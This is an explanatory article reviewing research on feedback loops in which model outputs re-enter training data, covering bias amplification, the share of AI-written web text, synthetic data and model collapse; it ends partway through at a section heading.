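# Feedback loops between language models and the society they learn from: harms in education, healthcare, employment, justice and social media

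## How a model can shape the data it later learns from

A machine-learning model is a program that finds patterns in records of past cases and applies them to new ones. Banks use such models to estimate who will repay a loan. People use language models, the kind behind chatbots, to write letters and answer questions. Both uses create new records, such as repayment histories and web pages, and developers train later models on those records, so one model can affect what later models learn. Researchers call this cycle a feedback loop, and they worry that it can carry errors or unequal treatment from one model to the next and sometimes make them worse.

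### How the two kinds of model learn

Developers first pretrain a language model by running an enormous collection of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers until it assigns high probability to whichever token (a word or a fragment of one) comes next. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), a mathematical study of repeated retraining, expresses the ideal result as Pₜ₊₁ = Qₜ, where Qₜ is how often each token follows a given context in the data for the next round, and Pₜ₊₁ is the probability that the retrained model assigns to each token in that context. Real training only approximates this, but it still teaches the model to reproduce the patterns in its data, whether people or models wrote the text.

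Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller sets of examples and judgments. They may ask people or another model which of two answers is better, and train the model towards the preferred answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a language model the US company released in September, describes pretraining on web text, other datasets and synthetic data (data that models produced), followed by further training to turn the model into an assistant. Paid workers choose between answers as part of this further training.

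Companies train each new model on newer data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text for Claude Opus 5, which came out on 23 July 2026. The company was still collecting some of the model's training data that month, so a page can become training data soon after it is posted.

A predictive model outputs a score or forecast about a person, place or event. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes how such models are usually built and used. The developer gathers past cases, each with a list of features x and a known outcome y, and fits a function f that estimates y from x. For a bank deciding on loans, x might include income and existing debts, and y is whether the borrower repaid. The bank doesn't know y for a new applicant, so it relies on the estimate f(x) and, in the simplest case, approves everyone whose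 score exceeds a threshold. Once the loan ends, the bank can add the new pair of x and y to its data and retrain the model.

### Inherited bias and feedback

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a model's outputs change the data that developers use to retrain it or to train a later model. A model can be badly biased without one. If past managers favoured men, a hiring model trained on their decisions will probably favour men from its first day of use. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) similarly distinguishes bias that already exists in the training data from "emergent" bias, which it treats as a feedback phenomenon.

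Retraining a model doesn't by itself create a feedback loop. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) borrows a distinction from the mathematics of dynamical systems between closed-loop systems, whose output returns as input, and open-loop systems, whose output never does. A lender that retrains its model every month on data that its own decisions didn't affect is running an open-loop system with memory.

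In speech recognition, an inherited bias can lead to a feedback loop. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa have understood non-native speakers less well than native ones. Pagan and colleagues point out that if those speakers give up on the product, their voices will be missing from the new recordings, and the next version may understand them even less. They infer this cycle from the documented accent gap and did not measure it.

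### Three routes back into the data

In a **text loop**, a model's output becomes training data for a later model. Suppose somebody translates a recipe with a machine translation system and posts the result. A crawler, the software that collects web pages for training, picks it up, and the next translation model learns from it. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) reports that Google researchers started watermarking their system's translations because of this possibility. Developers also create this loop deliberately when they train on synthetic data. One feared result is model collapse, in which repeated training on model output erases rare cases first and reduces general quality later.

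In a **decision loop**, a model's output guides a decision, and the decision changes what happens or what people record. A common example is a bank that turns down applicants with low scores. It never finds out whether they would have repaid, so its next model learns only from people whose scores were high enough to get a loan. Statisticians call this problem selective labels. The bank might instead lend to an applicant the model rates as risky, but at a higher interest rate, and the higher payments could push that person into default. Fybish and Susnjak (2026) use this case in *When Predictions Shape Reality* to illustrate a self-fulfilling prediction, which brings about the outcome it forecasts and therefore looks accurate. Their subject is performative prediction, which covers any prediction that changes the outcomes it predicts.

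In a **user loop**, a model influences what people write or choose, and their behavior becomes training data. Someone who has asked a chatbot for help with dozens of emails may start using its stock phrases in posts that she writes alone, so the model has influenced text that a crawler will find. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes the same loop in recommender systems, which pick the videos or products that a platform shows. Users' choices train the recommender, which then influences their next choices. Language-model developers also collect some user reactions directly. Anthropic, for example, may train on the chats and coding sessions of users who allow it, or who send feedback through a thumbs-up button.

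These routes overlap. An employee who has a chatbot draft a report and then rewrites half of it contributes to both a text loop and a user loop. *Technohybridism* (2026), a paper on AI and the language of communities, argues that machine-derived language can circulate among people and have consequences even if no model is retrained on it. Under the definition above, that language becomes part of a feedback loop only when it reaches a training set.

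### What the decision changes

Pagan and colleagues sort loops more finely, into five types, based on which part of the system a decision changes. These types covered every example they found in 24 papers on the subject.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward for a decision | Members of a group with low college admission rates stop applying |
| Individual | What a person is actually like | Recommended articles shift a reader's political opinion |
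| Feature | What the data show about the person | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | An employer learns about job skills only from the people it hired |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A higher interest rate makes default more likely |

Most of these are kinds of decision loop. An individual loop is also a user loop when it changes a person's taste, opinion or way of writing. The text loop fits the scheme least well. It is most like the model loop, since both act directly on the training set. But in a model loop the decision only controls which real outcomes enter the training set, whereas a text loop adds the model's own output, possibly in place of something a person would have written.

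Several types of feedback loop can operate at once, and they need different fixes. A bank that lends to a few rejected applicants at random will learn something about the people its model loop had hidden, but this doesn't help borrowers who defaulted because of their interest rate. Applicants may also react strategically. Someone who opens extra credit lines to improve their score changes the recorded features but not their ability to repay. Pagan and colleagues call such cases adversarial.

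### Loops that grow and loops that settle

*Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues, 2023) gives the simplest argument for alarm. Biased decisions produce more biased data, and training on those data produces a more biased model, whose decisions repeat the cycle. In the paper's toy model, bias is multiplied by β each round, so it grows whenever β is above 1. The researchers had some grounds for expecting β to be above 1, because others had found models that amplified the biases in their training data. But they did not fit the formula to the history of any real system.

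Whether a loop compounds depends on details that the formula leaves out. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of female healthcare workers that give no clue whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse, with twice as many labelled "nurse" as "doctor". An image-tagging model that always outputs the likeliest label will tag every new photograph "nurse". If the data starts with 300 photographs, 200 of them labelled "nurse", and gains 300 tagged by the model, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that draws its labels at random, in the proportions it learned, keeps the share at about two-thirds. This second loop is stable, but it preserves any imbalance in the original data.

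They also prove a limit on how much the bias can grow. Suppose each round adds m examples with human labels and k with model labels, and each round of training adds at most δ to the bias already in its data. The total added bias then never exceeds δ × (m + k)/m. This limit is 2δ with equal numbers of human and model labels, and 10δ with nine model labels for every human one. With no new human labels, the formula gives no limit. So a steady supply of human data can stop the compounding that Bohdal and colleagues fear. But the proof assumes that new human labels keep following the original pattern. User loops are a reason to doubt this, since people who have absorbed a model's habits no longer provide an independent correction.

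Engineers call a loop reinforcing if it magnifies a disturbance, and balancing or self-correcting if it dampens one. Fybish and Susnjak illustrate the difference with two hospital forecasts. In the first, a model predicts that a patient will die, and doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because of the prediction. The patient may then die, and the record confirms the forecast. In the second, a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, so staff arrange follow-up care that may prevent the return. The forecast was useful, but the record then shows it as wrong. Self-correcting loops therefore also need monitoring, because a model retrained on such records could start rating similar patients as safe, and they could lose the follow-up that kept them well.

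A loop can also settle at a harmful point. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size, one less interested than the other in a certain item. Users left if the platform did not recommend the item to them, and new users were more likely to belong to whichever group was larger at the time. The less interested group shrank from 504 members to 89 over 10,000 steps and stayed near that level, so the system was stable in the engineering sense. In another run, recommendations made clicks more or less likely, and the model's estimates settled about 0.2 away from users' true interest on a scale from 0 to 1, too high for one group and too low for the other. In a third run, the model at first underestimated one group's interest, but new click data removed the error. The runs show that a system can stop changing while it is still unfair, but the researchers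 chose the rules behind all three, so the sizes of the effects are weak evidence about real platforms.

### What a full demonstration has to show

A complete case has six links. For the bank they would look like this:

1. **Output:** the model gives an applicant a high risk score.
2. **Change in the world:** the bank charges more because of the score, and the applicant defaults on a loan that she would otherwise have repaid.
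3. **Change in the record:** the default enters the bank's data.
4. **Retraining:** the bank trains a new model on those data.
5. **Changed model:** the new model rates similar applicants as riskier than it would have done without the old model's influence.
6. **Harm:** those applicants pay more, or get no loan.

The second and fifth links are especially hard to establish because doing so requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can observe the whole chain in use, but most either simulate it or establish one or two links and infer the rest.

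Pedreschi and colleagues found only a handful of studies that examined the feedback loop in recommender systems, largely because platforms own the data and rarely publish them. The available datasets typically show what users chose but not what the platform had recommended to them, and outsiders don't know how often platforms retrain their models. Pedreschi and colleagues argue that a proper study would record the recommendations, the users' reactions and the retraining at every turn of the cycle. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) also calls for measurement at each retraining, and notes that existing results often contradict one another because researchers use different data and methods.

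Experiments on live platforms can test the early links in the feedback loop. Comparing users who saw recommendations with users who did not can show that the output changed behaviour. If the platform trains the next model on both groups together, the comparison can't show what that model learned. The two groups may also influence each other in the meantime.

Outsiders can identify how a language model's output might enter later training data, but not how much of it does. Anthropic confirms that Claude Opus 5 was trained on crawled pages, user conversations and synthetic data, but gives no amount for any of them. In a laboratory study, Taori and Hashimoto retrained language generators on mixtures of data that included the models' own output, and toxicity and repetition increased. This shows that retraining on such data can change a model. However, the researchers, rather than the public, added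 the output to the training data, and they did not study harm to readers.

Timing also makes these loops hard to study. Baumann notes that many fairness audits examine a model at a single moment, and researchers can't tell from such an audit whether the model inherited a bias or a loop has enlarged it. Bohdal and colleagues add that biases often become apparent only several years after a system goes into use. By then the organisation may have changed its model, customers and record-keeping, and an investigator has to work out which of those changes the old model caused.

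## How much machine-written text reaches training data

Model output reaches training data through crawled web pages, professional archives, the work of paid annotators, users' chats, labels that models assign, and synthetic data that developers make. The web is the only one of these sources that outsiders have measured at scale. By August 2026, roughly a quarter of the pages in a major public web archive contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share of such text in any leading company's training data remains unknown.

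### Web crawls

Common Crawl, a nonprofit, copies a large sample of the public web about once a month, and many developers build their training sets from its archive. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. They scored each page from 0 (human) to 1 (machine) with Open Pangram, a detector of word patterns typical of language models. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages scored 0.2 or more, the level at which the researchers counted a page as showing signs of AI authorship.

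The study's other headline figure, 35%, covers only the July pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, not the whole web. According to the Pew Research Center, 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl have a date in their code, and these are not a random selection. News articles and blog posts often have one, while a plumber's home page may not.

The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022, when very little machine-written text was online. Nearly all of those flags must be mistakes, and a commercial version of the same detector flagged far fewer of these early pages. An error of one percentage point hardly matters for .com pages. But the detector flagged only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages from 2026, so the study can't show whether they contain any machine-written text. The .gov figure for early 2026 is based on about five flagged pages out of 669.

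Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found much higher numbers in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages, from 2019 to August 2026, and corrected for detector errors. They estimate that 24% of pages in the latest crawl contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The figure was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. The overall share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with under 5 points a year in the previous two years.

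| Domain | Bestvater and colleagues, early 2021 | Bestvater and colleagues, early 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1% | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 0.8% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 0.6% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The ranking is the same in both studies, with .com pages well ahead. Visokay and colleagues also found more machine-written text on obscure sites. It appeared on 27.5% of pages on the domains with the fewest important links pointing to them, such as those of hair salons and dog walkers, compared with 11.6% on the few hundred most central domains. A developer that favours well-known sites would therefore collect less machine-written text than the average suggests.

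Neither study covers everything a developer might collect. Crawlers can't reach pages behind a login or on sites that block them, and Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with under 500 characters of main text. Their estimate therefore doesn't apply to most social media posts.

### What a detector can measure

A detector makes two kinds of error, and a good estimate has to correct for both. Let p be the true share of machine-written pages, s the share of those pages that the detector catches, and f the share of human-written pages that it wrongly flags. The share of all pages that it flags is then

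q = p × s + (1 − p) × f, which gives p = (q − f) / (s − f).

On one standard test, Open Pangram detected 72% of fully machine-written English text. If it did equally well on the Pew sample and wrongly flagged 1% of human pages, correcting for these errors would raise the 10% figure to (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.72 − 0.01), or about 13%. That is still far below 32.8%, so most of the gap must have other causes. Excluding short pages, which removed about 42% of everything in the archive, may explain part of it. The cutoffs also differed. Visokay and colleagues' version of the detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, compared with Pew's 1%, so it probably detected more machine-written text too.

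Researchers can measure a detector's false-positive rate, f, on old crawls, where almost every flag is a mistake. They can't measure its detection rate, s, on recent crawls, because nobody knows which pages a model wrote. Visokay and colleagues therefore took s from test collections, where Open Pangram caught between 66% and 100% of machine-written English text, depending on the collection. In other languages it caught 36%, in a test that used text from 2023 models. The paper's estimate allows for some of this disagreement, but its range for the overall share of machine-written text, 22.9% to 24.4%, still seems narrow.

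Detectors are less reliable on single pages than on large collections. Pew's two detectors agreed on 96% of 62,370 pages, but they would often agree by chance because both classified most pages as human-written. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. Site templates may also cause false positives. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 28.5% of pre-2022 pages that mixed English with another language.

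A flag also doesn't show how much a model contributed. Both studies put pages that a person wrote and a chatbot polished in the same category as pages that a chatbot wrote from scratch. The two kinds of page could affect a later model quite differently, since a polished page still contains a person's facts and ideas.

### Newly published websites

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked only at new material. They sampled web addresses that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, aiming for 10,000 a month and allowing one per site. They kept the longest paragraph from each page if it was in English and had at least 100 words.

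The researchers compared four detectors and chose Pangram v3. Binoculars caught every machine-written text in plain form but missed 11% when the texts were embedded in a web page's code. DivEye failed in most languages other than English. Desklib performed nearly as well as Pangram, which made no errors on texts above 50 words. However, the length test used only 20 human and 20 machine texts at each length, too few to reveal a small error rate. After choosing Pangram, the researchers applied for and received a grant from the company to use its detector.

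By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew's figure for dated pages happens to be the same, but it measures something different. The website figure is based on one page per site, so a spam blog counts as much as a national newspaper.

The researchers then tested six common beliefs about how this text affects the web. They compared the amount of AI text each month with a measure of the supposed effect.

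| Predicted effect | What they measured | Correlation | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas become more alike | Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | Yes |
| Writing becomes more cheerful | Share of pages with positive sentiment | 0.56 | Yes |
| Errors become more common | Share of claims that human fact-checkers refuted | −0.19 | No |
| Pages cite fewer sources | Outgoing links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | No |
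| Texts get longer but say less | How far a computer can compress the text | −0.02 | No |
| Writing styles converge | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | No |

The supported results are weaker evidence than they look, because AI text grew over the period and would correlate with anything else that rose during those years. A comparison between pages is more convincing. Pages classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than the rest, and their average positivity score was about twice as high. The four negative results don't rule out an effect, because an analysis of about three dozen monthly values could easily miss a small one. The study did not train any models, so it doesn't show whether this narrower range of content carries over to the next generation of models.

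### Newspapers and paid annotators

Developers also license text from publishers, and professional archives contain machine-written text too. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, a 2025 audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 US papers, used a Pangram detector and flagged about 9% of the articles as partly or fully AI-generated. The share was higher at small local papers. In a manual check of 200 flagged articles, 96.5% of authors had not disclosed any AI use, so developers could not rely on labels to exclude such articles. Medical records raise a similar problem, discussed in the healthcare section.

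Annotators, who write examples or judge answers, are usually paid per task, which gives them a reason to let a chatbot do the work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

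Most of the same team ran the task again on another platform, Prolific. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that about 30% of workers used a model. When the researchers told workers not to use one and showed them the abstract as an image, which made copying harder, estimated use fell from 27.6% to 15.9%. Summaries that seemed machine-written kept more of the key terms than human ones but were more alike. A buyer who checked each answer separately would notice the better quality but not the loss of variety. Both experiments date from 2023 and used a task that chatbots do well, so they are a poor guide to current rates in other kinds of annotation.

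### Chats and labels

Every conversation with a chatbot contains the model's own text as well as what the user typed or pasted in. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the privacy policies that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had in force in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train on chats by default. Most let users opt out, but some did not. The policies often left out essential details about how the companies handled this data.

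A model can also shape training data by labelling text it did not write. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) found in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* that, on 6,183 tweets and news articles, ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers, at about a thirtieth of the price.

Such labels can determine which human writing a later model is trained on. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how the AI company Hugging Face built FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The language model Llama 3 graded 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The team trained a small model to imitate those grades, ran it over 15 trillion tokens of web text and kept pages with a grade of at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9%. Models trained on the result did better on tests of knowledge, but the collection had proportionally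 more about history and education and less about entertainment, business and travel. A detector of machine-written text would not show that Llama 3's grades had helped select a human-written page.

### Synthetic data made on purpose

Developers now produce large amounts of synthetic text. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) call it a standard part of training in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* They had models rewrite web pages as tables, tutorials, lists of questions and answers, or maths problems, then trained small language models on equal parts rewritten and original text. Models trained with the maths version averaged 15.3 points across 12 tests, against 13.8 for those trained on the best ordinary web collection. The researchers released 486 billion tokens of rewritten text. An earlier dataset, Nemotron-CC, contains about two trillion.

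Developers can also check synthetic text before training on it. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek collected 600,000 worked answers from a version of its own model and kept only correct ones. This is easier for maths, where a program can compare the final answer with a known solution, than for essays.

A developer that makes its own synthetic data knows which documents are synthetic, which model wrote them and how much original text it mixed in, but it knows none of this about a chatbot's answer that somebody posted on a forum. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek says it added no synthetic data when it trained its base model, but noticed that some of the crawled pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), the company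 told the paper's reviewers that its base model, like most others, will have absorbed whatever AI text was already online. DeepSeek's statements confirm that the text loop reaches a training set in practice, but they don't show how much AI text there was or how it affected the model.

The distinction may not hold when developers rewrite crawled pages. If a chatbot wrote the original page, even a carefully made synthetic version inherits the page's mistakes.

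### What developers filter and disclose

Developers' published filters mostly check a page's form. The FineWeb team removed near-duplicate pages and those with too much repeated text, too many very short lines or too few lines ending in punctuation. None of these rules tests whether a model wrote the page, and chatbot text is punctuated well enough to pass the punctuation rule. Some website owners who oppose AI training serve machine-generated junk to crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found such pages in Common Crawl and one in the released FineWeb dataset, and concluded that public filters don't check whether content is correct.

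Filtering makes it hard to estimate the share of machine-written text in a training set from its share of the web. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) note in *Nemotron-CC* that the model-based filters behind FineWeb-Edu and a similar dataset discarded 90% of the data. Those filters could raise the share of machine-written text if they select for tidy explanations, or lower it if they select for established sites. FineWeb also combines 96 crawls going back to 2013, and the older ones contain almost no machine-written text. The 24% for a single crawl in 2026 is therefore not an estimate for any model's training data.

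Companies could settle the question by publishing their own counts of machine-written text in their training data, but their disclosures are vague. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that it uses "technical methods to acquire and filter" public data. DeepSeek has not released the data. A California law that took effect in 2026 requires developers to describe their training data, but King and colleagues expected little from it because it requires only high-level summaries and is hard to enforce.

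## What happens when models learn from or retrieve their own output

A model that learns from another model's text can lose whatever was rare in the original human data. In experiments where each model learns only from its predecessor's output, quality falls with each round, a decline known as model collapse. Including the original data in the training mix usually keeps the loss small. This evidence comes from mathematics and laboratory experiments. According to Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*, model collapse has not happened in any AI system in active use, although outsiders see too little of companies' training data to detect a mild case.

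### How rare cases disappear

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) divides model collapse into an early stage, when rare cases disappear, and a late stage, when the model's output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less. Several kinds of error build up over the generations. Statistical error arises because a finite sample may contain no example of something rare. A model can also be too simple for its data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. And the training procedure may fail to find the best version of the model, even with unlimited data. Shumailov and colleagues treat statistical error as the main cause, and it can produce collapse by itself.

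Suppose a dialect appears in 1% of a collection of letters. A model that has learned this share perfectly writes 100 new letters, and the next model learns from those alone. Each new letter has a 99% chance of not using the dialect, so the chance that none of them use it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, the next model would learn a share of zero and never produce the dialect. A larger sample makes this less likely, but rarer cases can still disappear. With 1,000 letters, the chance of losing the dialect falls to about 0.004%, but a dialect that appears in 0.1% of letters would still have about a 37% chance of being lost.

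If the dialect survives the first round, its share has probably changed, and the next round starts from the new share. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) shows that such a share is a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its current value. If no outside data comes in, a share that reaches 0% or 100% stays there, because a model that has seen only one kind of letter can write only that kind. Every run eventually reaches one of these extremes. A dialect that starts at 1% therefore has a 1% chance of taking over the whole collection and a 99% chance of vanishing.

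In one model that Jangjoo and colleagues simulated, the number of rounds before total collapse grew roughly in proportion to the sample size. This suggests that sampling error alone would take an enormous number of rounds to reduce a web-scale dataset to a single kind of text, though the rarest cases would disappear much sooner.

Measurements such as height show the same loss in another form. Suppose a model fits a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, to 100 heights. It then draws 100 new heights from the curve, and the next model fits those. Each model uses maximum likelihood, which picks the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. This method slightly underestimates the variance because it measures the spread around the sample's own mean. For n samples, the expected variance after one round is

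E[σ²ₜ₊₁] = (1 − 1/n) × σ²ₜ.

With n = 100, each generation multiplies the variance by 0.99 on average. After 100 generations, the average variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the original, again about 37%. The average is higher than the typical result, about 13%, because a few runs end with unusually large variance.

Shumailov and colleagues prove that collapse occurs even if a statistician corrects the estimate to keep the expected variance constant. As the generations continue, the variance still falls to zero with probability 1, and the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original data grows without limit.

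The researchers also tested a language model, Meta's OPT-125m, which has 125 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then had it read each passage of 64 tokens and write the next 64. They trained the next model on the resulting text, a dataset as large as the original. To measure how well each model predicted real articles, they used perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose between 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles had lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations scored above 34 but still below 115. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data each time, performance declined only slightly.

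The later models wrote more and more text that the first model would have been likely to produce, along with some that it would almost never have produced. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition made the output worse, and perplexity doubled compared with the original. Even these runs used some human writing, since the prompts always came from the real articles.

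### Replacing data and accumulating it

In the run without original data, each synthetic dataset replaced the one before it, which developers rarely do in practice. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, point out that Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion, presumably by adding new text to old.

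They compared the two approaches by training small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models' error on held-out stories rose with every round. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the error stayed level or fell for every model. The extra data doesn't fully explain this, because purely synthetic collections that grew at the same rate still made the models worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping a fixed original dataset even when it is machine-made.

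The mathematics is easiest to follow for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. We can count the squared error of the first model, trained on real data, as one unit. If each new batch of model-generated data replaces the last, every round adds another unit. If the batches accumulate, the newest one makes up only 1/i of the data by round i. Its random error shifts the result by only 1/i as much, which adds 1/i² to the squared error. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 units.

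| Data for each new model | Error added in round i | Total after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Newest synthetic batch only | 1 | 100 |
| Synthetic data only, in growing amounts | 1/i | about 5.2 |
| Original data and all synthetic batches | 1/i² | about 1.6 |

*What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) cites later work that claims the π²/6 limit holds for all models. It also describes a more realistic workflow, in which a developer accumulates data but can train on only a fixed-size sample of it. The original data then makes up a smaller share of each new sample, so the calculation for training on all the accumulated data doesn't apply directly.

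A model can also lose rare cases while its average error stays limited. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, the error kept rising even with accumulation, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces still varied in broad features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists competing definitions from a review that found eight. One counts any increase in error compared with training on real data alone, and another counts the disappearance of rare cases. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term in their mathematics only for error that grows without limit. A small group could therefore vanish from a model's output without the model collapsing by their definition.

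### How much human data is enough

The most optimistic recent claim is that a single outside data point is enough to prevent model collapse "in all cases" (King's College London, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'*, 2026). The announcement describes work by Jangjoo and colleagues, published in *Physical Review Letters* in May. Their preprint is more cautious, and describes the benefit of outside data as dependent on the model. The mathematics covers exponential families, a large class of standard statistical models that includes the normal distribution, and requires a new outside data point in every round of retraining.

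A single real data point can matter even among millions of synthetic ones. With M synthetic points per round, the real point has a weight of only about 1/M, but the variance of the random drift that causes collapse is also proportional to 1/M per round. Adding more synthetic data therefore reduces the real point's influence and the drift at the same rate, so the drift never overwhelms the real data.

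Avoiding collapse in this sense doesn't make a model accurate. Let m be the number of real points per round, q the true distribution and θ the model's parameters. Without any prior assumptions, the parameters end up wandering with long-run probabilities

p(θ) ∝ exp(−2m × D(q | θ)),

where D measures how far the model is from the truth. A statistician who had seen only 2m real observations would be left with the same uncertainty. Suppose a model estimates how many calls an office receives per hour, and the true average is 10. With one real count per round, its estimate would wander around 10 with a standard deviation of about 2.2, no matter how much synthetic data it used. With 100 real counts per round, the figure would be about 0.2.

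When Jangjoo and colleagues tried a standard prior with no real data in this kind of count model, the estimated average still collapsed to zero. This result contradicts another part of the university's announcement, which presents a prior belief as an alternative to outside data.

Other researchers find that a certain proportion of human data is necessary. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) proves that repeated training stays within a bounded region once the ratio of human to synthetic data passes a threshold. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports an upper limit on the safe share of synthetic data, which varies by task. Developers therefore have no single safe percentage for web-scale training. Shumailov and colleagues expect companies that crawled the web before chatbots became popular to have an advantage, because they already own a large collection of human text.

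### Copying the original proportions

Taori and Hashimoto's limit on added bias, from the first section, depends on the model as well as the share of human data. It equals δ/h, where h is the human share of each round's new labels and δ, which they call the calibration error, is the most bias that one round of training can add. Their proof requires this maximum to hold however the loop has changed the labels, as long as the kinds of input stay the same. A developer can therefore make a loop more stable by collecting more human labels or by making the model reproduce the proportions in its data more accurately.

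The way a model picks its words strongly affects δ. In sampling, the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. In beam search, it compares several continuations and keeps the most probable ones, which favours common phrases over rarer ones. When Taori and Hashimoto retrained language generators on their own output, toxicity and repetition grew much less with sampling than with beam search. They also stabilised beam search by deliberately overfitting the model, training it until it reproduced its training set very closely.

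Their image experiments also gave mixed results. When a model classified pictures of simple objects, the feedback loop stayed stable, even though some labels were much more common than others. When a model described who was doing what in a photograph, retraining significantly amplified gender bias. The model's calibration error in that second task had been large from the start.

These results help explain why collapse experiments disagree. Shumailov and colleagues generated their text with beam search, which probably reduced variety more than sampling would have. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used sampling and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a program picks less likely tokens. When newly generated text replaced the earlier training data, a low temperature made the error rise faster.

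### Models that learn from each other

A web crawl contains output from many models, so a new model will rarely learn only from its predecessor. Vu and colleagues simulated this with two copies of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They fine-tuned one copy on science questions and the other on school mathematics, and gave both the same collection of books. In each of 15 further rounds, both models wrote text, which the researchers pooled for the next round of training. They varied the synthetic share of the training data and measured the models' prediction error, or loss.

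| Synthetic share | Science model, science | Maths model, maths | Science model, maths | Maths model, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| None | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Half | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| All | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

When trained on an equal mix of synthetic and original data, each model got much better at the other's subject and hardly any worse at its own. The synthetic text had passed on some of what the other model learned from its private data. When trained on synthetic data alone, the maths model got much worse at maths.

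The models' answers also became more alike. With the equal mix, their similarity in meaning rose from 0.73 to 0.88 on science prompts and from 0.88 to 0.93 on maths prompts, where 1 is the maximum. Without synthetic text, similarity fell on both. On prompts from the shared books, it rose from 0.50 to 0.59 even without synthetic text, and to 0.64 with the equal mix. Some of the resemblance between commercial models may therefore come from shared human sources such as Wikipedia and Common Crawl.

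Vu and colleagues added no new human text after the start and never ran more than three models together. Still, the experiment suggests that a mixed web could spread useful knowledge between models while making them more alike.

### Whether bias grows before quality falls

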